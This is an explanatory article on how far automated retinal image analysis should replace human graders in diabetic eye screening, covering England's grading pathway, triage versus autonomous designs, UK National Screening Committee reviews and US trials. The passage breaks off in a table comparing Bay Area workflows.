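# Triage or full replacement: how far software should take over from human graders in diabetic eye screening

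## How eye photographs are graded, and where software can step in

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It can destroy sight, but people usually notice nothing in its early stages. Health services therefore photograph the eyes of people with diabetes at regular intervals, and trained graders search the photographs for signs of damage. England screened just over a million people in 2020–21, and each visit produces at least four photographs.

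Software can now read the same photographs and return a result of disease, no disease or ungradable. British documents use the term automated retinal image analysis system, or ARIAS, for such a program, though "automated grader" is plainer. People disagree about how much of the work it should do. Some would let software clear the patients who have no disease and leave everyone else to human graders. Others would let it decide alone. A third group wants a person to look at every patient's images and software to give a second reading.

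### The disease and its grades

High blood sugar makes the retina's blood vessels block, leak or grow where they should not. The UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), an external evidence review, divides the process into three stages. In background retinopathy, tiny bulges called microaneurysms form in the vessel walls and may leak a little blood, usually without affecting sight. In pre-proliferative retinopathy, the changes are more widespread and the bleeding is heavier. In proliferative retinopathy, the retina has lost so much of its blood supply that new vessels grow. These are fragile, bleed and scar, and can eventually detach the retina.

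Maculopathy is retinopathy that affects the macula, the central area responsible for fine vision. Leaking fluid makes the macula swell, which blurs central vision. Maculopathy can occur while the rest of the retina shows only background changes.

Screening looks for all this before symptoms appear, when treatment works best. By the review's figures, 33.8% of people with diabetes aged 12 and over in the UK had some retinopathy in 2017, and 12.3% had the sight-threatening kind. The disease also suits screening unusually well because, according to a training article in the professional magazine Optician, it passes through recognisable early stages and doctors know how each relates to the risk of losing sight.

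England's grades follow these stages. Each eye receives an R grade for retinopathy and an M grade for maculopathy, and the worse eye determines what happens to the patient. *Referable* retinopathy means disease serious enough to need surveillance or hospital care.

| Grade | What the photographs show | Referable? | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No retinopathy | No | Routine screening |
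| R1 | Background retinopathy: for example, any microaneurysm or haemorrhage | No | Routine screening |
| R2 | Pre-proliferative retinopathy, at lower risk (R2L) or higher risk (R2H) | Yes | Surveillance for R2L, routine hospital referral for R2H |
| R3 | Proliferative retinopathy, active (R3A) or treated and stable (R3S) | Yes | Urgent hospital referral for R3A, surveillance for R3S |
| M0 | No maculopathy | No | Depends on the R grade |
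| M1 | Signs of maculopathy | Yes | Surveillance or hospital, according to risk |
| U | Images too poor to grade | Not a disease grade | Another examination |

Graders tick the features they see on a form, and the screening software applies fixed rules to convert them into one of these grades. The rules are fine-grained. Under the NHS's *Features-based grading outcomes guidance*, if veins have a beaded outline in one quarter of the retina, the grade is R2L and the patient has more photographs taken in a surveillance clinic. If the beading appears in two quarters, the grade is R2H and the patient is referred to hospital.

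M1 is the least direct of the grades because the swelling that threatens central vision is a thickening of the retina, which a flat photograph cannot show. Graders look for surrogate markers, such as exudates (deposits left by leaking vessels) close to the centre of the macula. Some patients with these markers have no swelling, as a companion article in Optician explains, so even faultless grading of photographs will refer some people who need no treatment.

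### One patient's route through human grading

At screening appointments in England, staff use drops to widen the patient's pupils and take two photographs of each eye, one centred on the macula and one on the optic disc, where the nerve enters. Every set of images, whatever its quality, then goes to a primary grader.

Grading can stop after the primary grader if the images are adequate and the grader sees neither retinopathy nor anything else that calls for referral, according to the guidance for local programmes in *The management of grading quality* (Taylor and Widdowson, 2015). The patient returns for screening after 12 months, or after 24 if this is the second negative result in a row.

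As the one check, the screening software sends at least 10% of the normal sets, picked at random, to a secondary grader. In PHE Screening's *Diabetic eye screening* (2015), the programme's national grading lead told local leads to investigate every case in the sample where the first reader had missed referable disease. The sample is meant to monitor graders, and up to nine in ten normal results still rest on one person's reading.

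Now suppose the primary grader counts eight blot haemorrhages (small bleeds deep in the retina), which is the threshold for R2L. The images go to a secondary grader, who doesn't know the first grader's decision (Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues, 2025, *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening*). The secondary grader judges that one of the eight is a flame haemorrhage, which lies nearer the surface and which the NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme excludes from the count. That leaves seven blots, so the secondary grader chooses R1. Because the two graders disagree on whether to refer the patient, the images go to an arbitration grader, who can see both earlier grades and makes the final decision.

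If the arbitration grader upholds the R2L, a referral outcome grader decides where the patient should go. This grader is an ophthalmologist or a senior grader delegated by the programme's clinical lead, and may also be the arbitration grader. Patients graded R2L usually go into digital surveillance, where the screening service photographs them every three to six months. The images would have skipped arbitration if the first two readers had agreed on R2L, and the patient would have returned to routine screening if they had agreed on R1.

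Images showing proliferative disease (R3A or R3S) and ungradable images (U) take a shorter route. In the grading chart in the July 2023 edition of NHS England's *Diabetic eye screening*, they leave the primary grader on a separate branch, along with images showing signs of non-diabetic eye disease. The UK National Screening Committee describes that branch as going straight to the referral outcome grader. Macdonald and colleagues describe the secondary grader as reviewing R3 and U as well, but the NHS chart is the operational document.

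A set of photographs too poor to grade does not rule out disease, because a hazy picture may be due to a cataract or to blood in the gel that fills the eye. Under guidance that the NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme updated in March 2026, graders give a poor set the referable grade, rather than a U (ungradable), if it shows features of R2, R3A or M1. For sets graded U, the referral outcome grader can order new photographs, send the patient to hospital or arrange slit lamp biomicroscopy, in which an examiner looks directly into the eye through a microscope.

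The referral outcome grader needs more than the day's photographs for some decisions. The grader can tell stable treated disease (R3S) from disease that has become active again (R3A) only by comparing the new photographs with reference images taken around the time of discharge from hospital. A microaneurysm near the centre of the macula counts towards M1 only if the patient also reads the eye chart poorly, and the grader must then decide whether diabetes or another condition explains the poor sight.

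### Measuring how well a grader performs

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom it clears, and the false positive rate is the share of them whom it flags. These measures apply to human graders as well as to software.

Most automated graders use some form of score, and the *operating threshold* is the score at which an image counts as positive. Lowering the threshold finds more disease but also causes more false alarms. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have the disease, and the *negative predictive value* is the share of cleared people who do not.

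In an invented group of 1,000 patients, 100 have referable retinopathy. Software with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% flags 90 of those 100 patients and misses 10. Of the 900 without referable retinopathy, it clears 720 and flags 180. The table shows the results if the operator lowers the threshold, which raises sensitivity to 95% and reduces specificity to 70%.

| | First threshold | Lower threshold |
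|---|---|---|
| Missed disease | 10 | 5 |
| False alarms | 180 | 270 |
| Positive predictive value | 90 of 270 (33%) | 95 of 365 (26%) |
| Negative predictive value | 720 of 730 (98.6%) | 630 of 635 (99.2%) |

Missing five fewer patients means raising 90 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a false alarm leads to, which could be a minute of a grader's time or a hospital appointment.

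Predictive values also depend on how common the disease is. If there were 50 cases among the 1,000 patients instead of 100, the same software at the first threshold would flag 45 of them along with 190 healthy people, and its positive predictive value would drop from 33% to 19%. A high negative predictive value is easy to achieve when most people are well. A program that cleared all 1,000 patients in the first group without analyzing their photographs would have a negative predictive value of 90%.

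Any accuracy figure should be reported with what the software was meant to detect. In triage designs, the software often has to separate R0M0 from everything else, so flagging an R1 is correct, but it counts as a false alarm when the target is referable disease. The same program can therefore have two very different specificity figures that are both correct.

### Five ways to divide the work

In *triage*, software clears the patients it classifies as free of disease, and people grade everyone else. Triage takes two forms. In the *filter role*, software acts before the primary grader, and the patients it flags still go through every level of human grading. Scotland's programme, which has used an automated grader since 2011, works this way. In the *primary-grader role*, software replaces the primary grader, and flagged patients go straight to the secondary grader. In both roles, people also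 review ungradable image sets and, for quality control, a small sample of the cleared patients. The UK National Screening Committee's review proposes evaluating these two arrangements in live service.

Using software as the primary grader removes some arbitration as well as the first human reading. In the human pathway, a patient goes to arbitration when one reader would refer them and the other would not. In Macdonald and colleagues' chart of the new pathway, a patient flagged by the software returns to routine screening without a further opinion if the secondary grader finds no referable disease. Patients go to arbitration when the software has cleared them but the secondary grader, reading a sample of cleared patients, finds referable disease.

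A *human check of positives* is narrower than triage. Software grades everyone, and a person reviews only the patients it would refer, confirming each referral or cancelling it as a false alarm. The reviewer does not regrade patients with milder signs, whom the software has already sent back to routine screening.

When software is used as a *second reader*, a person reads every patient's images and the software also reads them. This design does not specify whether the person sees the software's result before or after forming a view, or who settles disagreements.

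In *autonomous grading*, software issues the screening result, positive or negative, and no human reads the images. The first person to examine a flagged patient's eyes is the clinician who receives the referral.

| Workflow | Who sees a patient the software clears | Who sees a patient the software flags | Who issues the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter role | No one, apart from a quality-control sample | Primary grader, then the other human levels as needed | Software for cleared patients, human graders for flagged ones |
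| Primary-grader role | No one, apart from a quality-control sample | Secondary grader, then arbitration and referral outcome graders as needed | Software for cleared patients, human graders for flagged ones |
| Human check of positives | No one, unless the programme adds a sample | One reviewer, before referral | Software for cleared patients, the reviewer for flagged ones |
| Second reader | A human reader | A human reader | A human reader |
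| Autonomous grading | No one | No one before referral | Software |

### Triage is autonomous for the patients it clears

The entry in the table's second column is "no one" in four of the five rows, apart from checks on a sample. Triage keeps people in the pathway only for the patients whom the software flags, although their presence has given it a reputation as the cautious option. A patient whom the software clears receives a result that no human has checked, exactly as under autonomous grading.

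In the invented group of 1,000, the software clears 730 people at the first threshold, 10 of whom have referable disease. Under either form of triage, a human check of positives, or autonomous grading, those 10 receive a reassuring letter and are next screened in a year or two. Checking a random 10% of the 730 would cover 73 people, including on average one of the 10. Such a sample can show over time that a program is missing disease, but it catches few of the patients who were missed. Macdonald and colleagues suggest enlarging the sample, temporarily or permanently, as a safety measure when software takes over. Only the second-reader design has a person look at the photographs of all 10, and that person may miss the disease too.

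The designs differ in what happens to the 180 patients flagged by mistake. In triage, graders spend time checking their photographs, and most of these patients never learn that software flagged them. Under autonomous grading, all 180 receive a referral.

Under triage, as under full replacement, software sends some patients home without a person looking at their photographs, so an objection to this applies equally to both. Anyone who accepts triage has already accepted most of what troubles people about autonomy. The objection is also weaker because most patients with normal results in England have had only one human reader. For them, triage replaces one unchecked reader with another, so it matters a great deal which of the two misses less disease.

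This equivalence holds only when the designs share a threshold, and in practice they may not. Software used as a filter usually passes on anything worse than R0M0, so people still read the images of patients with background retinopathy (R1). Software used without human review, or with a single reviewer for its positives, is more likely to have its threshold set at referable disease, so it clears R1 patients as well. The cleared group is then larger and can include patients with R2 whom the software has misgraded as R1.

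Full replacement also requires a different kind of output. For triage, "disease", "no disease" and "ungradable" are enough, because human graders then separate urgent R3A cases from R2L cases that can wait for surveillance. Without those graders, either the software must make that distinction or all positive cases go to the hospital eye service, which must sort them on arrival.

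## The case for triage

Most people who attend diabetic eye screening have no retinopathy, but a trained grader has to search all their photographs to establish that. Supporters of triage want software to take over this part of the work because it is large and repetitive. Graders would then spend their time on photographs that need judgement, and could overrule the software's false alarms.

The largest study in the UK National Screening Committee's March 2026 review covered 202,886 screening visits in North East London. Retinopathy was present at 34.6% of them, and referable disease at 14.9%. Software that clears only patients with no retinopathy (R0M0) could therefore clear at most about 65% of visits. If it also cleared background retinopathy (R1), the limit would be about 85%. Macdonald and colleagues put patients with no disease or low-risk disease at about 90% of the workload, but that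 figure presumably includes R1 and is too high for a filter that clears only R0M0.

Supporters also point to the growing number of UK adults with diabetes, which rose from 1.5 million in 2000 to 4.5 million in 2024. The forecast for 2050 in the same review is only 4.9 million, so most of the pressure comes from past growth. In October 2023 England also began to screen its lowest-risk patients every two years, which removes some of the normal photographs that software would otherwise clear. The remaining images still take people minutes to process, while software takes seconds, as the leader of the North East London study points out in Digital Health's *The case for scaling AI in screening for disease*.

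Graders can overturn a false alarm, but they rarely see a patient whom the software has wrongly cleared. Macdonald and colleagues therefore conclude that high specificity matters less in triage than elsewhere, so a programme can set a low threshold to catch more disease. They add that any estimate of savings must account for the time graders spend on false alarms, and that someone should check whether the software's result sways the graders (anchoring).

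Peter Scanlon, the clinical lead of the English screening programme, wanted a low threshold, with software removing only patients with no retinopathy and graders looking at every image with any sign of disease. In his response to a 2021 consultation, reproduced in the UK National Screening Committee's *Major programme modification* (2021), he strongly objected to software that would separate patients who need referral from those who do not. According to the committee's summary, all the stakeholders who commented wanted software to separate patients with any retinopathy from those with none.

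A medical statistician explained that R1 matters, even though it does not lead to a referral, because the programme needs to know who has it to decide who can safely wait two years. Under the two-year rule as Macdonald and colleagues describe it, software that overlooks a few microaneurysms could double the time until the patient's next photographs. With Scanlon's threshold, a grader also still sees any patient whose R2 the software has mistaken for R1.

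### From the 2016 assessment to the 2024 proposal

Both forms of triage go back to a 2016 health technology assessment by Adnan Tufail of Moorfields Eye Hospital and colleagues. Such assessments study whether a technology is effective and affordable enough for a health service to adopt. According to the UK National Screening Committee's 2021 review, Tufail's team directly compared three automated graders and examined two uses for software in the English pathway, as a filter before the primary grader or as a replacement for the primary grader.

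Macdonald and colleagues report that both arrangements saved money in the assessment by Tufail's team, and that the team considered them the most promising of the possible positions for the software. Tufail co-wrote the Macdonald paper, so it is not an independent evaluation of his team's work.

In 2019 the UK National Screening Committee received a proposal to use software in these roles in England. A second proposal, in 2024, focused on replacing the primary grader. A secondary grader would still grade a random 10% of the sets that the software cleared. The proposers expected the change to require fewer human grading sessions and so lower the programme's costs.

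### How the two roles treat the same patients

The table uses four invented patients to show how the roles differ. It lists the people who would look at each patient's photographs, not counting the random samples for quality control.

| Patient | Human grading today | Filter role | Primary-grader role |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retinopathy, software clears | Primary grader | No one | No one |
| No retinopathy, software flags by mistake | Primary grader | Primary grader | Secondary grader |
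| Background retinopathy (R1), software flags | Primary and secondary graders | Primary and secondary graders | Secondary grader |
| Pre-proliferative retinopathy (R2), software flags and graders agree | Primary, secondary and referral outcome graders | Primary, secondary and referral outcome graders | Secondary and referral outcome graders |

A filter saves human work only on the patients it clears. Software used as the primary grader saves a reading on three of the four patients, all but the healthy one it flagged by mistake. This saving is the main attraction of the 2024 proposal.

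Using the software as the primary grader saves more than using it as a filter, but it removes a safeguard. Suppose the secondary grader miscounts the haemorrhages in the fourth patient's eye and enters R1. Today, or with a filter, the primary grader's R2 would conflict with that entry and the images would go to arbitration. Software in the primary-grader role reports only "disease", which fits both R1 and R2, so the patient would return to routine screening without a further opinion. Macdonald and colleagues note that software in this role could return a full set of grades instead. A programme could then send conflicts over referral to arbitration, but the software would need to be accurate at every grade.

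The statistician who responded to the 2021 consultation said that the secondary grader was not the more experienced of the two readers, and thought experienced graders were more useful as first readers because disease missed at that stage might never be found.

Replacing primary graders with software would also shift all its false alarms to secondary graders, who in England now see few normal photographs apart from the 10% sample. There could be many false alarms, because the three systems that matched human graders' sensitivity for referable disease in the North East London comparison all had lower specificity. The UK National Screening Committee's 2026 review judged that this made the systems better suited to filtering. It said that any programme using one as the primary grader should measure how secondary graders behave when more patients reach them.

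On this evidence, using software as a filter is the safer way to start. Nothing changes for the patients it flags, so the only new risk is to those it clears. Using software as the primary grader carries the same risk and also changes the human part of the pathway.

### Scotland's filter

Scotland's national screening programme has used software called iGradingM as a filter since 2011. The programme takes one photograph of each eye (England takes two) and uses drops only if small pupils have spoiled the picture. iGradingM then clears patients whose images are of adequate quality and show no retinopathy, and passes all the others to a level 1 human grader.

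If the level 1 grader agrees that a set is abnormal or ungradable, it goes to a level 2 grader. The level 2 grader sends sets that show maculopathy or more than mild retinopathy to level 3. The final grade determines when the patient is next screened, or whether they go to a surveillance clinic or to hospital.

The UK National Screening Committee's 2021 meeting paper calls iGradingM a level 1 grader, which can mislead because a human level 1 grader reads everything the software flags. Scotland is therefore a precedent for using software as a filter, but not for the 2024 English proposal, which would remove the first human reading altogether.

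Sources also disagree about how to classify Scotland's software. Macdonald and colleagues call it rules-based, while the committee's reviewers class it as machine learning that works on features its designers chose in advance, such as microaneurysms. Either way, it is older than the systems now on offer to England, which learn what to look for from labelled photographs. England can therefore learn more from Scotland about the workflow than about the software it would buy.

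Little has been published even about the workflow, although the programme has run for so long. The UK National Screening Committee's 2021 review found evidence that iGradingM performed well, but little about what it was like to introduce and use. The statistician said more bluntly in response to the consultation that "we have no independent evidence from Scotland."

The 2026 reviewers also had a study by Fleming and colleagues (2024), which used 744 images from the Scottish programme's external quality assurance. Level 1 and level 2 graders reading these images had a sensitivity of 95.8% for any retinopathy. iGradingM alone did worse, as did the complete pathway of software followed by human graders. However, the test was unusual because about 91% of the images showed retinopathy, the set contained extra difficult cases, and the graders were not making decisions about patients. The results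 therefore cannot be used as miss rates for ordinary clinics, but they are evidence against the idea that later human grading will make up for what software misses.

### The UK National Screening Committee's position

The committee advises ministers in all four UK countries on screening and judges proposals against published criteria. Its reviewers have applied those criteria to automated grading twice.

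| Criterion | 2021 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate test with a suitable cut-off (criteria 4 and 5) | Met | Met for some systems |
| Evidence from good trials that the programme benefits patients (11) | Not met | Not met |
| Acceptable to professionals and the public (12) | Not met | Outside the review |
| Value for money (14) | Not met | Not met |

In 2021 the UK National Screening Committee concluded that some automated graders were accurate enough for a single reading of the images, but nobody had shown how adding software to the screening pathway affected patients. The economic results favoured software, but the studies covered no more than a year and did not account for two-year screening intervals. The committee was asked to approve further research before any decision. It agreed that systems with acceptable performance should be introduced in stages, with a clear end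 date after which it would review all the evidence.

In that year's review, the UK National Screening Committee's reviewers wrote that one system, EyeArt v2.1, "may be safe and provide better value for money", and recommended further investigation of its implementation. Macdonald and colleagues later described the review's findings more positively, saying the evidence was sufficient to consider certain systems safe and better value than human grading.

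Experts and other interested parties then completed a specification in 2025 for the software that England might adopt. To qualify, a system must be at least as sensitive to sight-threatening disease as current practice. Equal sensitivity to any retinopathy is desirable but not essential, a looser standard than Scanlon asked for four years earlier. A system could therefore meet the essential requirement and still miss more R1 than human graders do.

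The UK National Screening Committee's second review, in March 2026, drew mainly on seven studies that compared commercial systems with human graders. The reviewers judged that some systems met the accuracy criteria and others did not, so a buyer cannot treat automated graders as interchangeable. For the effect on services, they relied on four before-and-after studies from Spain and the United States, which measured outcomes such as how many people attended screening and how many went on to further examinations. None of the four measured whether fewer people lost their sight or took place in an organised national or regional programme. The reviewers found no eligible UK cost-effectiveness study published since 2020.

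They nonetheless judged that there was enough evidence for an in-service evaluation, in which screening services would use the software on real patients and study the results. The software could serve as either a filter or the primary grader. Only systems with sufficient sensitivity, regulatory approval and no sign of bias by age or ethnicity would be eligible.

The UK National Screening Committee opened a consultation on the review on 11 May 2026 and closed it on 3 August. In its announcement, *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence in the diabetic eye* (2026), it said it would consider the responses before updating its recommendation. It does not appear to have issued an update as of October 2026, so it still does not recommend automated grading in the UK's diabetic eye screening programmes, even though Scotland uses it.

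### No one has tested the whole British pathway

The 2026 review found no study in which software replaced the primary grader, human secondary and arbitration graders did their usual work, and the final grades could be compared with those of an all-human pathway. Supporters of the 2024 proposal are asking England to adopt an arrangement whose parts researchers have tested separately.

This is a serious objection because the parts of the pathway affect each other. A secondary grader who has just dismissed twenty false alarms may look less carefully at the next patient, who has disease. Or the grader may trust the software too much and refer patients without disease. Accuracy figures for software working alone cannot predict either response, or the effect of sending fewer cases to arbitration. Macdonald and colleagues warn that if the pathway as a whole becomes even slightly less specific,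 the additional referrals could lengthen hospital waiting lists and delay treatment for other patients.

Supporters can answer that more studies on stored photographs will not fill this gap, because no one can observe how graders respond to the software until they work with it. They can also point out that most normal results from human graders go unchecked too. They propose putting the software into service and monitoring it more closely than a programme normally monitors a human grader.

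The plan in the UK National Screening Committee's 2026 review includes several ways to do this:

- People would check more than the usual 10% of cleared patients, at least for a time.
- Researchers would use the cases that went to arbitration to find out what kinds of error the software and the human graders made.
- Services would report results separately for each screening centre and by age, sex and ethnicity.
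- Monitoring would continue afterwards, because manufacturers update their software and an update can change how it performs.

The proportion of software-cleared image sets that people check at the start matters most for safety. An evaluation could begin with people reading every cleared set and reduce the proportion as results came in. This would save little or no work at first, but patients would have about as much protection as they have now. The readers should not know which sets the software had cleared, or they might expect to find nothing.

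The evaluation also needs a comparison group. Two of the four before-and-after studies had no concurrent one, which made it impossible to separate the effect of the software from that of other changes in the service. England would have the same problem if it simply switched the software on and counted referrals. It could instead randomly assign some centres to use software and others to continue with human grading. That would come closer to the trial evidence that the committee's criteria call for, although it would take years to show any difference in sight loss.

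An in-service evaluation of this kind is the right response to the objection. The committee accepted much the same idea in 2021, but five years later its reviewers had still found no study of the complete pathway. Until a service runs one, the case for triage in England rests on the accuracy of the software by itself and on Scotland's experience with a different version of the design.

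## The case for full replacement

England's triage proposals depend on a programme that already invites every patient and employs people to grade the photographs. Most people with diabetes live in places without such a programme. About 80% of people with diabetes live in low- and middle-income countries, where systematic screening is often limited or absent, according to a 2026 review in the magazine Retinal Physician. Most of the world's estimated 233,000 ophthalmologists practise in high-income countries. The United States has many specialists but no national screening programme, and fewer than two-thirds of its adults with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations.

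Supporters of autonomous grading point to places where patients would often not be screened at all without it. A program that misses one case in eight may compare poorly with a good human grader, but in these places it still finds the other seven, which no one would otherwise have looked for.

They also argue that speed matters. In the usual American form of remote grading, clinic staff take the photographs and a specialist elsewhere reads them days later, when the patient has gone home and may ignore a letter or a call. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which as few as 5–30% of patients with referable disease saw an eye specialist after remote screening. Software typically returns a result in 30 seconds or less (Cleland, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for DR screening*),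 so staff can discuss it and arrange a referral before the patient leaves. On this view, even having a person check only the positive results does harm, because patients would have to wait again.

A camera in a primary care clinic also spares patients a separate appointment. In *Estimates of the Percentage of US Adults With Diabetes*, Gibson (2019) calculated from a 2016 survey that 87.7% of American adults with diabetes had contact with a primary care doctor. Sanil Joseph, who worked on an Australian trial of the software, told the Centre for Eye Research Australia that people with diabetes have many appointments and often put seeing other specialists ahead of eye care.

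### How an autonomous examination runs

The clinic needs a retinal camera, a connection to the software and a trained operator, who need not be an eye specialist. *AI-Human Hybrid Workflow Enhances Teleophthalmology for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Dow, Khan and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical procedure, used at clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area. The patient sits in a dark room for two minutes with eyes closed, which widens the pupils without drops. A medical assistant then takes the same two photographs of each eye as in England.

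The software checks the quality of the photographs before it looks for disease. IDx-DR, the program that the Bay Area clinics used, rejects all four photographs if one is inadequate. The assistants could retake them up to four times before accepting an ungradable result. If the photographs are adequate, the software reports whether the patient has more-than-mild retinopathy, the American category for disease that needs a specialist. Patients with a positive or ungradable result are referred to an ophthalmologist, and the others repeat the test in 12 months.

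Clinics can automate the referral too. *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI* (Diaz, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in a trial of another program, EyeArt, at two community clinics in San Diego County. The result goes straight into the patient's electronic record, which creates a referral and prompts the primary care doctor to approve it. If the result is positive, staff process the referral to a retina specialist within 24 hours. If the photographs are ungradable, they process a referral to an ophthalmologist within 72 hours. The doctor approves the referral but does not grade the photographs, so the grading is still autonomous.

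Ungradable photographs can undo much of the convenience. In the Bay Area, IDx-DR could not grade 446 of 1,222 sets, more than a third, and each of those patients needed an in-person examination. Retina specialists could grade about 93% of the sets they read. *Targeted Interventions Lead to Quality Improvement in Year 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share the software could grade rose from 62.3% to 71.2% after the programme retrained its operators. Dilating drops would probably have helped more. In the trial that led to IDx-DR's authorisation, staff used them when the software could not assess the first photographs, and the software could then grade 96.1% of patients.

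### What US regulators have authorised

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 through De Novo review, its route for new kinds of medical device. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) describes IDx-DR as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) recruited 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at primary care clinics for *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, the study the FDA relied on. They compared the software's results with those of a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin. The centre's graders had wide-angle stereoscopic photographs and optical coherence tomography, a scan that shows swelling of the macula directly. This is a harder standard than human grading of the same flat photographs the software read.

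More-than-mild retinopathy was present in 23.8% of participants. IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, exceeding the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the investigators had set in advance. The study measured how well the software detected disease, but it had no comparison group, so it could not show whether using the software led more patients to receive care.

More-than-mild retinopathy is close to England's referable retinopathy but not identical to it. The more-than-mild category begins at level 35 on a research scale and also includes macular swelling. Dow, Khan and colleagues note that an eye with microaneurysms and cotton wool spots (pale patches where the retina has lost its blood supply) reaches level 35, although the same eye counts as mild on another common scale.

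Three systems now have FDA authorisation or clearance:

- Digital Diagnostics sells IDx-DR under the name LumineticsCore. The company says that more than 1,000 clinics have it.
- Eyenuk's EyeArt received clearance in 2020. It reports vision-threatening retinopathy separately from more-than-mild retinopathy, so a clinic can tell which patients are more urgent. In a pivotal trial of 942 people, which Diaz and colleagues summarise, its sensitivity for more-than-mild disease was 96% and its specificity 88%.
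- AEYE Health's AEYE-DS detects more-than-mild retinopathy. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, compared it with experts at a reading centre in three studies of more than 1,200 patients without a previous diagnosis. The team included company staff.

Developers are also trying to make the equipment cheaper. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports a 2023 study, funded by Digital Diagnostics, of a version that needs only a handheld camera and one photograph of each eye.

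These authorisations do not cover everyone with diabetes. Diaz and colleagues selected participants according to EyeArt's authorised use, so they excluded anyone already diagnosed with retinopathy or macular swelling. They also excluded pregnant women and people with persistent visual impairment or previous laser treatment or injections in the eye. The Bay Area programme excluded patients with known retinopathy to comply with IDx-DR's labelling.

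### Trials of what happens to patients

Wolf and colleagues ran ACCESS, a randomised trial of autonomous grading at a US diabetes centre for young people. They assigned 164 patients aged 8 to 21 to either an eye examination with the software during a diabetes appointment or a referral to an eye specialist, with scripted education about why the examination mattered. All 81 patients in the software group completed an examination. In the referral group, 18 of 82 (22%) did so within six months.

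The difference is very large, but it comes mainly from doing the examination on the spot. If the clinic had taken the photographs and sent them to a human grader, nearly every patient would presumably still have completed the test. An earlier American trial by Mansberger and colleagues, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Ophthalmology*, supports this. Among patients offered remote screening with a camera and human readers, 94% had an examination in the first year, compared with 56% of those sent to a specialist. Wolf and colleagues considered comparing the software with remote human grading, but chose the specialist visit because it was the standard of care. They recommend that future studies make the comparison with remote grading.

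In ACCESS, 16 of the 25 patients with a positive result from the software (64%) also went on to see a specialist. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the other group, but those were the same 18 patients who had gone for a first examination, and none of them had retinopathy. People who have just learned that they may have eye disease have a stronger reason to go than people whose doctor has told them to have a check. A retina specialist later reviewed the software group's photographs and put the software's specificity at 78.9%, which implies that about 15 of the 25 positives were false alarms.

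The trial has two other limitations. The FDA had not cleared the software for people under 22, and at least one author was affiliated with Digital Diagnostics, the software's developer.

RAIDERS, a trial in Rwanda, tested the effect of speed more directly. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that the researchers screened 827 patients and randomised the 275 whom the software would refer. Half received the software's result immediately, and the other half received advice later, after human grading. In the immediate group, 51.5% attended their referral, compared with 39.6% in the delayed group, and the immediate group went sooner. This is the best evidence for the argument from speed, because patients in both groups had photographs and a positive software result. The gain of 12 percentage points was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and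 almost half the patients who had an immediate result still did not attend.

People can also deliver immediate results. Pedersen, Cuadros and colleagues (2021), in *Redesigning Clinical Pathways for Immediate Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Results*, had optometrists read the photographs on the spot to imitate immediate results from software. *Diabetic retinopathy screening with automated retinal image analysis* reports that follow-up improved at a clinic for low-income patients in an American city when staff introduced automated analysis at the visit, with people supervising the software. Human review causes a delay when the reviewer is elsewhere or busy. A clinic that can reach a reviewer within minutes can still give patients a fast result that a person has checked.

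*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* looks at the specialist's time rather than the patient's attendance. It describes a clinic in Bangladesh where patients queue without appointments. Because another patient is always waiting, the time a specialist saves by not examining healthy eyes goes to someone else. The clinic completed more consultations with the software than without it.

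The saving matters because patients are queuing, so a clinic with fixed appointments and empty slots would gain less. The trial also took place in a single health system with only three specialists, and the patients had neither symptoms nor a history of diabetic eye disease. The result plausibly applies to other overloaded clinics, but it concerns how many patients a specialist can see and cannot show whether fewer of them lost their sight.

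Evidence from routine service shows a smaller gain than ACCESS did. Johns Hopkins Medicine introduced IDx-DR at some of its primary care sites in 2020. According to the UK National Screening Committee, the share of patients with an annual eye examination rose by 7.4 percentage points at those sites between 2019 and 2021 and fell by 0.3 points at the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 7.6 points, about a tenth of the difference in ACCESS. The comparison sites make this stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after study, but clinics were not assigned at random.

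Studies from 2025 and 2026 have not yet settled the case for full replacement. A 2025 meta-analysis, *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, linked automated screening to higher attendance after a referral and suggested instant results as the most likely reason. Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, studied 3,745 Johns Hopkins patients and found that more African-American patients saw a specialist where clinics used the software. They call the analysis exploratory and urge caution.

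The San Diego trial should be more informative. Diaz and colleagues published the protocol in October 2025, before they had results. They plan to randomise at least 722 adults to EyeArt or the usual referral and count completed examinations after 90 days. They expect completion to rise from 59% to 69%, far less than in ACCESS. The starting figure also weakens the claim that patients would go unscreened without software, because about 59% of patients at these clinics, which serve people with poor access to care, had been screened in the previous year anyway.

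### Three workflows in the San Francisco Bay Area

The Bay Area programme is the most direct test of whether a human check cancels the benefit of speed. It began in September 2019 and screened 2,243 adults through Stanford University's eye institute and affiliated clinics. In *Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program*, Dow, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared what patients did after receiving a result that called for referral from remote human readers, from IDx-DR alone, or from IDx-DR followed by a human reader.

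| Workflow | Time to result | Patients due for referral | Patients seen at the eye institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | Up to 7 days | 117 | 14 (12.0%) |
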